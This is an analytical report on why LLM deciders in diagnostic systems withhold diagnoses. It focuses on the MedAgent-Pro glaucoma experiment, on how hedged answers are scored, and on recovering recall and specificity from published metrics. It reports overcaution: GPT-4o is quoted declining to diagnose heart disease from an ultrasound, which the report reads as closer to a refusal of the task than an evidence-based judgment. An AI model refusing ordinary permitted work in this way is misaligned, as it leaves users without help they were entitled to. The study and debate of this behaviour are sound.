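# Why language models withhold a diagnosis when findings are missing or conflict

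## How a language model makes the final decision in a diagnosis

A diagnostic system is software that uses information about a patient to judge whether a disease is present. Many recent systems use large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large amounts of text and answer in ordinary language. In most of these systems, separate tools or models each examine one piece of evidence, such as a scan or a blood test, and report a clinical finding. A finding that counts towards the diagnosis is an *indicator*. An *aggregator* then combines the indicators into one answer. An *LLM decider* is an aggregator that is a language model. It receives all the findings and gives the final diagnosis.

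A language model making the final decision in a diagnosis sometimes gives no diagnosis when the evidence seems to support one. *MedAgent-Pro* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reported this for glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, when the most important finding was missing or when one finding was normal and several others were abnormal. Whether this is a fault depends partly on what information the model receives and how it uses it.

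### From several findings to one answer

HetMedAgent, a system for heart patients, is a fairly clean example. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*, built it from specialist models and a general-purpose LLM. One specialist model reads the electrocardiogram (the recording of the heart's electrical activity) and another reads the heart ultrasound. Each writes its finding as text and attaches a confidence score *c* between 0 and 1. The system then computes a conflict score *δ* for each finding, which rises as the finding's meaning departs from that of the others. Confidence and conflict together give each finding a weight:

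*wᵢ* = *cᵢ*(1 − *δᵢ*) / Σⱼ *cⱼ*(1 − *δⱼ*)

With only two findings the conflict scores are equal and cancel out, so confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 give weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

The system writes the weights into the prompt next to the findings instead of using them in a sum. The LLM reads all of this together with the patient's age, symptoms and history, then produces a decision with reasons. A finding with weight 0.6 need not have one and a half times the influence of a finding with weight 0.4. The designers chose this approach because combining the findings by formula would require calibrated probabilities over a shared list of labels, which free-text reports on different kinds of test do not provide. If a separate uncertainty score exceeds a threshold, the case goes to a clinician.

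Other systems let the LLM make the final decision for a similar reason: a vote count discards the arguments behind the votes. In *MDAgents* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024), a "decision-maker agent" bases its decision on the other agents' discussion or reports. The main model in *ConfAgents* (2025) likewise weighs evidence reports instead of tallying their suggestions.

A fixed rule can make the final decision instead of a language model. Doctors use such a rule in CURB-65, a pneumonia score that gives one point each for confusion, raised urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. A *weighted-score decider* also adds up points, but it gives some indicators more weight than others and returns "sick" when the sum reaches a set level. Majority voting is also a fixed rule, and the system in *Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification*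 (2026) uses it. A language model reads each radiology report five times, the majority verdict becomes the diagnosis, and the model then writes an explanation for it. A system can therefore use language models at nearly every step without having an LLM decider.

The remaining option is a trained classifier, a statistical model that uses past cases with known answers to learn how much each input should count. Outside medicine, *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) tests a classifier that combines three language models' verdicts on whether company accounts follow reporting standards.

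Designers also combine these methods. In Lu, Lin and Zhang's *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026), a fixed rule makes the decision when a panel of LLM "specialists" clearly agrees. Another LLM arbitrates only when some specialists accept a diagnosis and others reject it.

Some LLM deciders can gather more findings before they commit to a diagnosis. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) tested one called MIRA in a simulated hospital record system, where it questions a simulated patient, orders tests and then makes a diagnosis. It was right in 88.9% of 574 emergency cases. On a subset of 311 cases, it was right in 87.8%, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians working under the same conditions. In the test used in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the system must choose which questions to ask, which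 tests to order and when to commit, with costs attached. A system like this can order a test when a finding is missing, whereas an LLM decider with a fixed set of findings must answer with what it has or decline to answer.

### Normal, abnormal, uncertain, missing

Doctors usually test for a blood clot in the lung with a CT scan. The finding is abnormal if the scan shows a clot and normal if the vessels are clear. It is uncertain if the radiologist cannot tell, for example because the patient moved during the scan, and missing if nobody ordered a scan.

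An uncertain finding and a missing one both leave the diagnosis open, but they call for different responses. A blurred scan may still rule out a large clot, and repeating it may or may not help. If nobody has ordered a scan, there is no imaging evidence for or against a clot, and ordering one could settle the question.

Confusing a missing finding with a normal one is more dangerous. If nobody measures a pneumonia patient's urea, a careless user of CURB-65 adds no point for it, just as if the urea were normal. The total then looks reassuring partly because a test wasn't done. Language models have a similar problem. HetMedAgent activates only the specialist models for which it has data, so if nobody performed an ultrasound, the only sign of this is that the LLM has no ultrasound finding to read.

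Written case records make it even harder to tell an absent finding from one that was never checked. *MeDxAgent* (Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues, 2026) presents a consultation system and tests it on a simulated patient who replies "I don't know" whenever the case description lacks the requested information. The patient gives this reply about tests that were never done, but also about symptoms the real patient did not have if the description doesn't mention their absence. The system partly compensates with a component that lists the evidence still needed, both in general and to distinguish between the leading candidate diagnoses.

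Conflict is a relation between findings, not a fifth state that a single finding can be in. Even when every finding is clear, some can support a diagnosis while others count against it, as when three indicators are abnormal and one is normal.

### "Sick", "healthy", "cannot tell" and no answer

A model can answer "sick" or "healthy", which describe the patient, or "cannot tell", which means that the findings do not settle the question. It can also refuse without making any claim about the patient or the evidence, for instance by advising the user to see a doctor, and it might do so however good the evidence was. The wording does not always show whether the model judged the evidence insufficient or refused the task. A reply that the case is difficult and needs a specialist could be a fair reading of limited evidence or a stock phrase.

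Neither the panel that Lu and colleagues designed nor MeDxAgent can finish with "cannot tell". In the panel, each specialist votes KEEP, REFUSE or NEUTRAL on each candidate diagnosis. REFUSE means that the specialist rejects the diagnosis, not that it declines to answer, while NEUTRAL means that it does not have enough evidence. When the panel asked an addiction specialist about a narrowed artery in the neck, for example, NEUTRAL was the only sensible vote. But if two of three specialists vote NEUTRAL, the system falls back on the lead model's initial judgement, which can only be accept or reject. MeDxAgent stops when one diagnosis reaches 95% confidence or after 20 turns. At the turn limit, it returns the leading candidate, however weak.

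An *abstention option* is an explicit answer, such as "unable to determine", that the model is free to choose. *Withholding* means giving no positive diagnosis where one could be given, whether the model hedges, refuses or picks the abstention option. *Premature judgement* is the opposite fault of giving a definite answer when the available findings do not settle the question. Calling a sick patient "healthy" is a stronger claim than hedging, but the two look the same in the results once researchers reduce every reply to yes or no.

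Some researchers count non-answers separately. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tallies replies to respiratory questions that contain no explicit recommendation on how urgently to seek care. ChatGPT-5.5 gave 2 such replies out of 150, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave 3 and Grok 4.1 gave 6. These numbers are small, but the questions were about urgency, not diagnosis.

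### Two meanings of "conservative"

Wang and colleagues call the LLM decider's approach in the glaucoma study "conservative", but the word is ambiguous. In diagnosis it usually means reluctance to answer "sick", whereas in triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care, a conservative decider sends more people to hospital.

MIRA is an example of caution in the triage sense. Ferber and colleagues gave a modified version of it 80 constructed cases of pneumonia or lung clots and asked whether each patient needed admission. It recommended admission for every patient who needed it, but also for 3 of the 22 pneumonia patients and 6 of the 20 lung-clot patients who could have gone home. The samples are small, but all the errors were unnecessary admissions, which most people would call cautious.

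Both uses of "conservative" mean avoiding the mistake that someone fears more. In triage that is usually under-triage, which *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* links to late recognition of life-threatening illness. Over-triage also does harm, because it takes scarce resources from sicker patients and crowds the department. In diagnosis the feared mistake may be a false label and the treatment that follows. The *decision threshold*, the probability of disease above which a decider answers "sick", describes this more exactly. A conservative decider has a high threshold in diagnosis and a low one in triage, where the answer is "admit" instead of "sick".

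Language models can treat a case as less urgent than it is when they lack information. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support*, which used real emergency-department conversations, found that under-triage was common when critical context was missing, while over-triage often followed words such as "bleeding" or "trauma".

### Measuring a decider

Suppose a decider judges 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are sick. It finds 80 of the sick and wrongly flags 20 of the healthy.

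| | Decider answers "sick" | Decider answers "healthy" | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Patient is sick | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Patient is healthy | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Five measures come out of this table:

- *Recall*, or sensitivity, is the share of sick patients whom the decider diagnoses as sick: 80/100 = 0.80.
- *Specificity* is the share of healthy patients whom it calls healthy: 880/900 ≈ 0.98.
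- *Precision* is the share of its positive diagnoses that are correct: 80/100 = 0.80.
- *Balanced accuracy* is the average of recall and specificity: about 0.89.
- *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is 0.80.

Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 0.96, but calling all 1,000 patients healthy would still score 0.90. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, would be only 0.50 for that strategy, because its recall is 0 and its specificity is 1.

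F1 leaves out the 880 healthy patients the decider correctly cleared. It also depends on how common the disease is. If half of the 1,000 patients were sick and the decider kept the same recall and specificity, it would find 400 of the 500 sick patients and wrongly flag about 11 of the healthy ones. Precision would rise to about 0.97 and F1 to about 0.88, while balanced accuracy would stay the same.

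Published F1 scores are also calculated in different ways. *Weighted F1* is the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer, weighted by the number of cases for which that answer is correct. The decider in the table has a weighted F1 of 0.96 because most patients are healthy, so the F1 for healthy patients makes up most of the average. *IFRS Compliance Verification* reports weighted F1 scores of 0.817 for the trained classifier, 0.713 for the best single language model and 0.671 for majority voting. These scores can be compared with one another, but not with an F1 for sick patients alone.

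### The competing views

One view of withholding is that the model's decision threshold is too high, so it needs too much evidence before it answers "sick". Another is that the model combines findings badly, relying on some indicators and neglecting others, which Wang and colleagues also suggest in the glaucoma study. A third is that guessing is a more common fault than withholding, and *STAGE-Med* (2026) lists "premature diagnostic convergence" among the weaknesses of existing multi-agent systems. The last is that withholding is often right because the available findings don't settle the diagnosis.

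## The glaucoma study that reported the behaviour

The claim that a language model withholds a diagnosis comes from a small experiment in a March 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues. The paper presented MedAgent-Pro, a system that works through medical images step by step, and mainly aimed to show that it diagnoses better than a language model that only looks at the image. Wang and colleagues built two versions of the final step, one in which an LLM made the decision and one that used a weighted score. The LLM version did far worse on glaucoma, and they gave excessive caution as one of the reasons.

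### From an eye photograph to four indicators

MedAgent-Pro makes one plan per disease and applies it to each patient. One component retrieves medical guidelines, and GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts text and images, turns them into steps. Each step names an object, a tool and an action, such as an eye photograph, a segmentation model (which outlines structures in an image) and outlining the optic disc. For each patient, GPT-4o selects the steps that the available data allow. A full glaucoma examination also includes an eye pressure measurement, a scan of the retinal layers and a visual field test, but the test set contained only eye photographs, so the system skipped those tests.

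The photographs come from REFUGE2, which Wang and colleagues describe as 1,200 colour images with expert labels for glaucoma. They do not state how many of the images show the disease. Each photograph shows the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the cup, a hollow in the middle of the disc. The system looks for four indicators:

- The *vertical cup-to-disc ratio* is the height of the cup divided by the height of the disc. Glaucoma destroys nerve fibres, and the cup widens as they die. One example in the paper uses 0.6 as the limit above which the ratio counts as abnormal.
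- *Rim thickness* concerns the ring of nerve tissue between the cup and the edge of the disc. In a healthy eye the ring is usually thickest at the bottom, then at the top, then on the nose side, and thinnest towards the temple. The system checks whether the eye follows this order.
- *Peripapillary atrophy* is wasting of the tissue around the disc.
- *Disc haemorrhage* is bleeding at the disc.

A segmentation model outlines the cup and disc, and a short program then measures the cup-to-disc ratio and the rim. The system has no such tool for atrophy or haemorrhage. Instead, a vision-language model describes the image, and a "summary agent", which is GPT-4o again, condenses the description to "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

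The four findings differ a good deal in quality. Wang and colleagues measured this by using each one alone as the diagnosis. They report percentages, so an F1 of 65.9 is 0.659 on the usual scale, and their "mACC" is balanced accuracy.

| Indicator used alone | How the system obtains it | Balanced accuracy (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Cup-to-disc ratio | Segmentation and code | 81.7 | 65.9 |
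| Rim thickness | Segmentation and code | 70.8 | 31.3 |
| Atrophy around the disc | Description of the image | 81.0 | 74.6 |
| Disc haemorrhage | Description of the image | 66.8 | 29.6 |

Wang and colleagues call the cup-to-disc ratio the gold standard in clinical practice, but in this test atrophy matched it on balanced accuracy and clearly beat it on F1. Ordinary medical knowledge would give no reason to expect this, and there is no sign that anyone told GPT-4o how reliable each finding was.

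### Two ways to reach the verdict

The LLM decider is GPT-4o. Because its reply is usually long, the summary agent reduces it to "yes" or "no" for scoring.

The rival is a weighted-score decider, which Wang and colleagues call the MOE (mixture-of-experts) decider. A language model has a part here too, since it assigns the weights, but arithmetic produces the answer:

*s* = Σᵢ *wᵢxᵢ*

Here *wᵢ* is the weight of indicator *i*, and *xᵢ* is 1 if the indicator is abnormal, 0.5 if it is uncertain and 0 if it is normal. The decider answers "sick" when *s* reaches a threshold *θ*, and "healthy" otherwise.

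In the one glaucoma case that the paper follows from start to finish, the cup-to-disc ratio is 0.624 and counts as abnormal. Atrophy is abnormal, haemorrhage is uncertain and the rim is normal. The weights are 0.3 for the ratio, 0.3 for the rim and 0.2 each for atrophy and haemorrhage, so the score should be

0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.60.

The paper prints 0.65, apparently a slip. Either number is well above the threshold of 0.4, so the answer is "sick".

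These settings make it rather easy to reach "sick". Any two abnormal indicators are enough, whatever the other two are, and so are four uncertain ones, which add up to 0.5. The weights also rank rim thickness above atrophy, although atrophy was a much better guide when used alone. Wang and colleagues do not explain how they chose the threshold. If they tuned it on the photographs they used for testing, the comparison favoured the weighted score over GPT-4o.

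The weighted score also produces a number for each patient, so researchers can move the threshold and see how the results change. The LLM decider gives only a category, so Wang and colleagues could compare only the weighted score with the winners of the REFUGE2 competition, whose published results use AUC, a measure that covers every possible threshold. The weighted score reached an AUC of 95.1, against 88.3 for the winning team. Without a number for each patient, nobody can check whether a lower threshold would have fixed the LLM decider's results.

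### The results for glaucoma

Wang and colleagues then gave both deciders different sets of indicators.

| Indicators supplied | Weighted score: balanced accuracy (%) | Weighted score: F1 (%) | LLM decider: balanced accuracy (%) | LLM decider: F1 (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cup-to-disc ratio, rim thickness | 87.0 | 55.0 | 71.5 | 55.4 |
| Cup-to-disc ratio, atrophy | 93.8 | 78.7 | 69.7 | 52.0 |
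| Rim thickness, atrophy | 80.4 | 70.4 | 52.8 | 14.3 |
| Cup-to-disc ratio, rim thickness, atrophy | 90.1 | 81.5 | 73.3 | 61.3 |
| All four | 90.4 | 76.4 | 75.9 | 44.8 |

Without the cup-to-disc ratio, the LLM decider's F1 was 14.3 and its balanced accuracy was 52.8, barely better than the 50 it would get by giving every patient the same answer. The weighted score had an F1 of 70.4 with the same two indicators, the rim and atrophy. Atrophy alone scored 74.6, so GPT-4o would have had about five times the F1 if it had ignored the rim and repeated the atrophy finding.

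The LLM decider also did badly in the other rows, though less dramatically. No set of indicators brought it up to the level of the cup-to-disc ratio alone or atrophy alone, on either measure. When it had both, its F1 was 52.0, lower than either achieves alone. A missing key finding can't explain that score, because the key finding was present.

In one case, with the cup-to-disc ratio and rim thickness, the LLM decider had almost the same F1 as the weighted score (55.4 against 55.0), although its balanced accuracy was far lower. This is probably because GPT-4o missed more of the patients with glaucoma but also raised fewer false alarms. Wang and colleagues do not report recall and specificity separately, but a reader who knows the share of glaucoma cases can calculate both from F1 and balanced accuracy.

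Adding haemorrhage to the other three indicators lowered the F1 of both deciders, by 5.1 points for the weighted score and by 16.5 points, from 61.3 to 44.8, for the LLM decider. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the haemorrhage finding, which was often positive in healthy eyes. This seems right, so the LLM decider's lower F1 is poor evidence of caution. Its balanced accuracy rose slightly, from 73.3 to 75.9. If most of the people photographed were healthy, a rise in balanced accuracy together with a fall in F1 suggests that the decider answered "sick" more often and was often wrong when it did.

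### How the authors explained the gap

Wang and colleagues describe the LLM decider as conservative in two ways. They write that language models "often fail to make a definitive diagnosis" if the cup-to-disc ratio is missing, and that when there are several indicators, the models "may hesitate to confirm glaucoma even if only one appears normal".

Earlier in the same paper, Wang and colleagues explain the gap differently, writing that the LLM decider often "focuses on only a subset of indicators" and overlooks the rest. The two explanations are hard to reconcile. A model that lets one normal finding outweigh three abnormal ones has certainly taken the normal one into account, but it could be overlooking the others or requiring all the findings to agree. A model that withholds a diagnosis when the cup-to-disc ratio is missing might require more evidence in general, or it might rely on the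 ratio and little else. Wang and colleagues did not run a test that would distinguish between the two explanations.

The table supports one of their two observations better than the other. The row with rim thickness and atrophy does show that performance collapsed without the cup-to-disc ratio, but it is only one row, and it does not show whether GPT-4o asked for the missing ratio, called the patients healthy or did some of each. No row isolates the hesitation over a single normal finding. Patients with one normal indicator and several abnormal ones can appear only in the rows with three or four indicators, where they are mixed with patients who have every other pattern. To show the effect, Wang and colleagues would have had to report separately how often each decider called those patients sick. They may well have noticed the hesitation while reading GPT-4o's replies, but they do not describe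 how they found it.

### What the experiment did not measure

The paper gives no count of hedged answers and prints no reply from the LLM decider, and its worked glaucoma case ends with the weighted score. The scoring step could also hide a hedged diagnosis. Suppose GPT-4o had written that the eye looked suspicious but that it needed the cup-to-disc ratio to be sure. The summary agent could record "uncertain" for an indicator, but it had to choose "yes" or "no" for the final diagnosis. It would presumably have chosen "no", the same answer as for a patient whom GPT-4o judged healthy.

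If the study counted hedges as "no", a hedge about a sick patient was scored as a missed case, while a hedge about a healthy patient was scored as a correct answer. A model that always hedged would then get the same scores as one that confidently called every patient healthy. Wang and colleagues tested LLaVA-Med, a model trained on medical images and text, which tended to classify every patient as healthy and scored 50.0 on balanced accuracy and 0.0 on F1.

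It's also unclear whether GPT-4o and the weighted score were given the same evidence. The weighted score uses a category for each finding, so a cup-to-disc ratio of 0.624 counts as "abnormal", just as 0.9 would. In the worked case, atrophy counted as "abnormal" although the description mentioned only an unclear disc edge that might be related to atrophy. If GPT-4o received such descriptions and the raw numbers, its evidence was less definite than the formula's, and some hesitation would be reasonable. In the first version of the paper, Wang and colleagues write only that they feed all the indicators into the model. In a later version, they write that the alternative to the weighted score takes "all raw indicators", which makes it more likely that GPT-4o received the less definite evidence.

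The paper does not include the decider's prompt either. If the cup-to-disc ratio was missing, for example, GPT-4o may have seen a note saying that nobody had measured it, or it may have seen only the other two findings. A model could respond quite differently to these two inputs. The ablation also covers only one model and one disease, with no repeated runs or error margins to show how much the numbers might vary by chance. GPT-4o's results on a set of eye photographs are narrow evidence for the general claim that "LLMs tend to adopt a conservative diagnostic approach."

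### A smaller gap on heart disease

Wang and colleagues also compared the two deciders on heart disease. They used MITEA, a collection of 536 three-dimensional heart ultrasound images from 143 people. Because some of its seven diagnostic categories had few examples, they merged them all into "heart disease" and "healthy". The system computed four indicators: the ejection fraction (the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat), two measurements of the ventricle's diameter, and its muscle mass adjusted for body size.

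The LLM decider had an F1 of 44.1 and a balanced accuracy of 63.8, compared with 52.6 and 66.8 for the weighted score. The gap in F1 was 8.5 points here and 31.6 points on glaucoma with all four indicators.

The small gap on heart disease has at least two possible explanations. GPT-4o may have been less likely to withhold a diagnosis because all four heart indicators are numbers from segmentation and code, with no vague descriptions among them. But the weighted score was also mediocre on heart disease. If the measurements were poor, no decider could have done much with them, and the gap would be small however GPT-4o behaved. Wang and colleagues removed the cup-to-disc ratio in the glaucoma experiment but did not repeat the heart experiment with different sets of indicators.

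### The later versions drop the word "conservative"

By mid-2025 Wang and colleagues had rewritten the paper. They made the weighted score the standard final step, calling it "structured fusion", and kept the LLM decider for comparison, calling it "flat fusion". They report that structured fusion did better than flat fusion on glaucoma at every number of indicators, but they do not repeat the comparison for heart disease.

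Their explanation is shorter than in the first version. They write that explicit weights lead to more balanced decisions, "whereas VLMs [vision-language models] often focus on partial cues". This repeats the explanation about overlooked indicators from the earlier part of the first version. They removed the statements about missing information and about hesitating over one normal finding, along with the table with the F1 of 14.3.

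The paper later appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Conservative diagnosis does not appear in its abstract or in a third-party summary of the conference version. This does not mean that Wang and colleagues retracted the observation, since authors cut side results for many reasons and the rewritten paper had to cover three more datasets than a glaucoma test alone would need. Still, they stopped relying on the observation within a few months, and kept the explanation that the problem lies in how models combine findings.

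Other details also changed, which makes the versions hard to compare. In the first, the models that describe atrophy and haemorrhage include LLaVA-Med and VisionUnite, a specialist eye model. In the second, Wang and colleagues name GPT-4o as the original source of these descriptions and test VisionUnite as a replacement, which raises the F1 from 76.4 to 79.1. Yet the main glaucoma result is 76.4 in both versions. On heart disease, the weighted score's F1 rose from 52.6 to 72.3. The later system also checks the steps that lead to each finding and discards those it rates as unreliable. According to the third-party summary, the system now excludes a haemorrhage finding from the diagnosis if it can't determine it, whereas the first version would have counted it as half abnormal.

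### GPT-4o without the system

In the first version, the only replies that show GPT-4o declining to diagnose come from a different test, in which it received the images without any of the system's measurements. Wang and colleagues print two of these replies. Given a photograph of the back of the eye (a fundus photo), GPT-4o listed the other examinations that doctors normally use and answered, "It is difficult to diagnose glaucoma based on this fundus photo alone." Given a heart ultrasound, it offered to describe the image but replied that it could not "directly diagnose heart disease" and that this required professional analysis and a doctor.

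The glaucoma reply is a fair statement about the evidence, since a doctor would also want the eye pressure and a visual field test. The heart reply reads more like a refusal to do the task, because no further test would have changed it. Wang and colleagues treated both as refusals. Their results table has dashes instead of scores for GPT-4o, with a note that it refused to give a clear diagnosis in most cases. The LLM decider was the same model but has scores throughout, so either it gave a clear diagnosis much more often once it had measurements, or the summary agent turned its hedged replies into definite answers.

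In the rewritten paper, Wang and colleagues replace the dashes with scores. GPT-4o alone has a balanced accuracy of 56.4 and an F1 of 21.1 on glaucoma, and 56.8 and 28.1 on heart disease. The main text does not explain how they scored a model that had refused most cases. A firmer prompt could have made it answer, a newer release of GPT-4o could have been more willing to answer, or the researchers could have begun to count refusals as "no". With a firmer prompt, the scores would reflect GPT-4o's poor reading of the images. If the researchers counted refusals as "no", the low F1 would partly reflect how often it refused.

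According to the third-party summary of the conference paper, Wang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the system's tools without its workflow. GPT-4o failed to write the code that computes the cup-to-disc ratio, even with a segmentation model and a coding module available. It still reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4 and an F1 of 52.3, about as good as the LLM decider with all four indicators and far above the 14.3 that the decider scored with rim thickness and atrophy. The conditions differed, since GPT-4o could look at the photograph and the LLM decider apparently received only the findings. But performance collapsed in only one of the two cases without a computed ratio, so the missing ratio may not fully explain the collapse.

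## What withholding does to recall and F1

Scoring hedges as "no", as Wang and colleagues probably did, can change a decider's results a great deal. Take the decider from the earlier example, which found 80 of 100 sick patients, wrongly flagged 20 of 900 healthy ones and scored 0.80 on recall, precision and F1. Suppose it now hedges on 40 of the 80 sick patients it would have found, and the researchers count each hedge as "no":

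- Recall falls to 40/100 = 0.40.
- Precision falls to 40/60 ≈ 0.67.
- F1 falls to 2 × 40 / (2 × 40 + 20 + 60) = 0.50.

Specificity stays at 0.98, because no answer about a healthy patient has changed. Accuracy drops only from 0.96 to 0.92, so a paper that reported accuracy alone would hide most of the drop in recall and F1.

### Other ways to score a hedge

Researchers could leave out the 40 hedged patients. The decider is then scored on 60 sick patients, of whom it found 40, so its recall is 0.67. Its precision and F1 are also 0.67. With these scores, it looks like a somewhat weaker decider rather than one that misses most of the sick.

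Leaving hedges out lets a decider raise its score by declining the hard cases. If it had hedged on the 20 sick patients it missed, its recall would be 80/80 and its F1 would be 0.89, although it would have found no more patients. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023) warn in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* that dropping borderline results can similarly overstate a test's accuracy, because only the clear cases remain.

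The alternative is to keep hedges as a third class and report *coverage*, the share of cases in which the decider commits to an answer. Here coverage is 96% overall, but only 60% among the sick. Of the 100 sick patients, the decider called 40 sick and 20 healthy and left 40 undecided. It also called 20 sick patients healthy before it started hedging, so the number it falsely reassures has not increased. Whether it has become worse depends on what happens to the 40 undecided patients. If they get another test, hedging adds time and expense, but if they go home, the recall of 0.40 is the right number.

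A real decider would presumably hedge on some healthy patients too. Suppose it also hedges on 100 of them, 10 whom it would have flagged and 90 whom it would have cleared. Coverage is now 86%, and the same set of answers gives very different scores:

| Treatment of hedges | Recall | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Count as "no" | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Leave out | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Count as wrong | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

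Counting hedges as "no" raises specificity slightly above its value without hedging, because every hedge about a healthy patient counts as correct. The last row instead counts a hedge as a missed case if the patient is sick and as a false alarm if the patient is healthy. Medical statisticians call this rule "intention to diagnose". *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends it, together with a table that lists positive, indeterminate and negative results separately. Stahlmann and colleagues cite work showing that the rule can bias accuracy estimates substantially. Because it counts every hedge as an error, its results are best read as a lower limit on performance.

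In this example, 40 of the 140 hedged patients (29%) are sick, compared with 10% of all patients. A hedged patient is therefore more likely to be sick, and counting the hedge as "no" discards that information. If the decider refused at random, a hedge would carry no such information. Stahlmann and colleagues describe a proposal to treat intermediate results differently from uninterpretable ones, because an intermediate result still gives the doctor some information about the patient, whereas an uninterpretable one is closer to a missing result.

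Glaucoma researchers already deal with this problem in other tests. Banister, Ramsay and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulties with defining diagnostic accuracy study outcomes*, compared four imaging techniques on 943 people referred for suspected glaucoma and found that 4–8% of the outputs were indeterminate, for reasons such as poor image quality. In the competition described in *AIROGS* (de Vente, Vermeer and colleagues, 2023), algorithms had to state separately whether a photograph was good enough to grade. The human graders who labelled the photographs could answer "ungradable", but this counted against their sensitivity or specificity if the final label showed the photograph was gradable. A fair test of an LLM decider would need something close to this rule, which penalises withholding only where an answer was possible.

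### Working back to recall

Given *p*, the share of patients who are sick, the published balanced accuracy and F1 are enough to calculate recall *r* and specificity *s*. As shares of all patients, the correctly diagnosed sick are *pr*, the missed cases are *p*(1 − *r*) and the false alarms are (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*). F1 is therefore

*F* = 2*pr* / (*pr* + *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)).

Balanced accuracy *B* is the average of *r* and *s*, so *s* = 2*B* − *r*. Putting this into the equation for *F* simplifies the denominator to *r* + 1 − 2*B*(1 − *p*), and solving for *r* gives

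*r* = *F*(2*B*(1 − *p*) − 1) / (*F* − 2*p*).

For the LLM decider without the cup-to-disc ratio, balanced accuracy *B* is 0.528 and F1 *F* is 0.143. If 10% of the patients are sick, recall is 0.143 × (−0.0496) / (−0.057) ≈ 0.12, and specificity is 1.056 − 0.12 ≈ 0.93.

### How many of the photographs showed glaucoma

The 10% comes from the dataset. In *REFUGE Challenge*, Orlando, Fu and colleagues (2019) released 1,200 photographs, of which 120 show glaucoma. They divided the photographs into three sets of 400, each with 40 glaucoma cases, so the share is 10% whether Wang and colleagues tested on one set or all three.

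However, Wang and colleagues name the dataset as REFUGE2, which *REFUGE2 Challenge* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) says has 2,000 photographs, not the 1,200 that the glaucoma study describes. The plan for that competition, *2nd Retinal Fundus Glaucoma Challenge* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2020), adds 800 new photographs to the original 1,200 and gives the ratio of glaucoma to other cases as 2:8. If that ratio applies only to the new photographs, the combined set has 280 glaucoma cases in 2,000, or 14%.

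A share of 14% is impossible given the published scores, because rim thickness alone would then have a recall of 207% and haemorrhage alone 276%. The scores for rim thickness rule out anything above about 12%. If Wang and colleagues tested BioMedClip (balanced accuracy 58.1, F1 21.3) and RetiZero (50.8 and 18.4) on the same photographs, the range narrows further, because these two models would also have recalls below 0% or above 100% at most values of *p*. Together, the scores allow only a share between about 9.9% and 10.2%, or one below 2%, which doesn't match any version of the dataset.

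The scores can also be checked against the size of the test set, because the patient counts behind them must be whole numbers. With 40 sick and 360 healthy patients, only certain scores can occur. In *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, Fazekas and Kovács (2023) turned this idea into a formal test that tries every possible pair of counts to see whether any reproduces the published scores after rounding. The glaucoma study has 14 pairs of scores for single indicators and combinations, and nine of them fit a set of 40 and 360. For most of these, an arbitrary pair of scores would fit only about one time in a hundred, and for those with the lowest F1, about one time in ten. Nine matches are therefore very unlikely to be luck, and they suggest that Wang and colleagues tested on one of the sets of 400. The same scores could come from all 1,200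 photographs, but then nearly all the underlying counts would have to be multiples of three.

The other five pairs do not fit. They are the scores for rim thickness alone, for the weighted score with the cup-to-disc ratio plus either the rim or atrophy, and for the LLM decider with the ratio and atrophy and with all four indicators. One is off by only a tenth of a percentage point. By the standard of Fazekas and Kovács, a mismatch proves that either the scores or the assumed set-up is wrong. Perhaps Wang and colleagues averaged several runs, left out photographs on which a tool failed, or made a typing error. The recalls calculated for these rows are less certain than the others.

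### The recovered figures

The percentages below are calculations from the published balanced accuracy and F1, with *p* = 10%. Wang and colleagues did not report them.

| Indicators supplied | LLM decider: recall | LLM decider: specificity | Weighted score: recall | Weighted score: specificity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cup-to-disc ratio, rim thickness | 45 | 98 | 89 | 85 |
| Cup-to-disc ratio, atrophy | 41 | 98 | 92 | 95 |
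| Rim thickness, atrophy | 12 | 93 | 62 | 98 |
| Cup-to-disc ratio, rim thickness, atrophy | 47 | 99 | 82 | 98 |
| All four | 66 | 86 | 85 | 96 |

The same calculation for each indicator alone gives a recall of 68% and a specificity of 96% for the cup-to-disc ratio. Recall and specificity are 76% and 66% for rim thickness, 63% and 99% for atrophy, and 62% and 71% for haemorrhage.

The LLM decider found fewer of the sick patients than the weighted score did in every row, which fits Wang and colleagues' description of it as conservative. In the first row, the two deciders have almost equal F1 scores but make opposite mistakes. GPT-4o found 18 of 40 sick patients and raised 7 false alarms, while the weighted score found about 36 and raised about 54 false alarms.

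Without the cup-to-disc ratio, the only whole-number counts that fit are that the LLM decider, GPT-4o, found 5 of the 40 sick patients and raised 25 false alarms, while the weighted score found 25 and raised 6. GPT-4o missed far more patients but also raised more false alarms, which caution alone would not produce.

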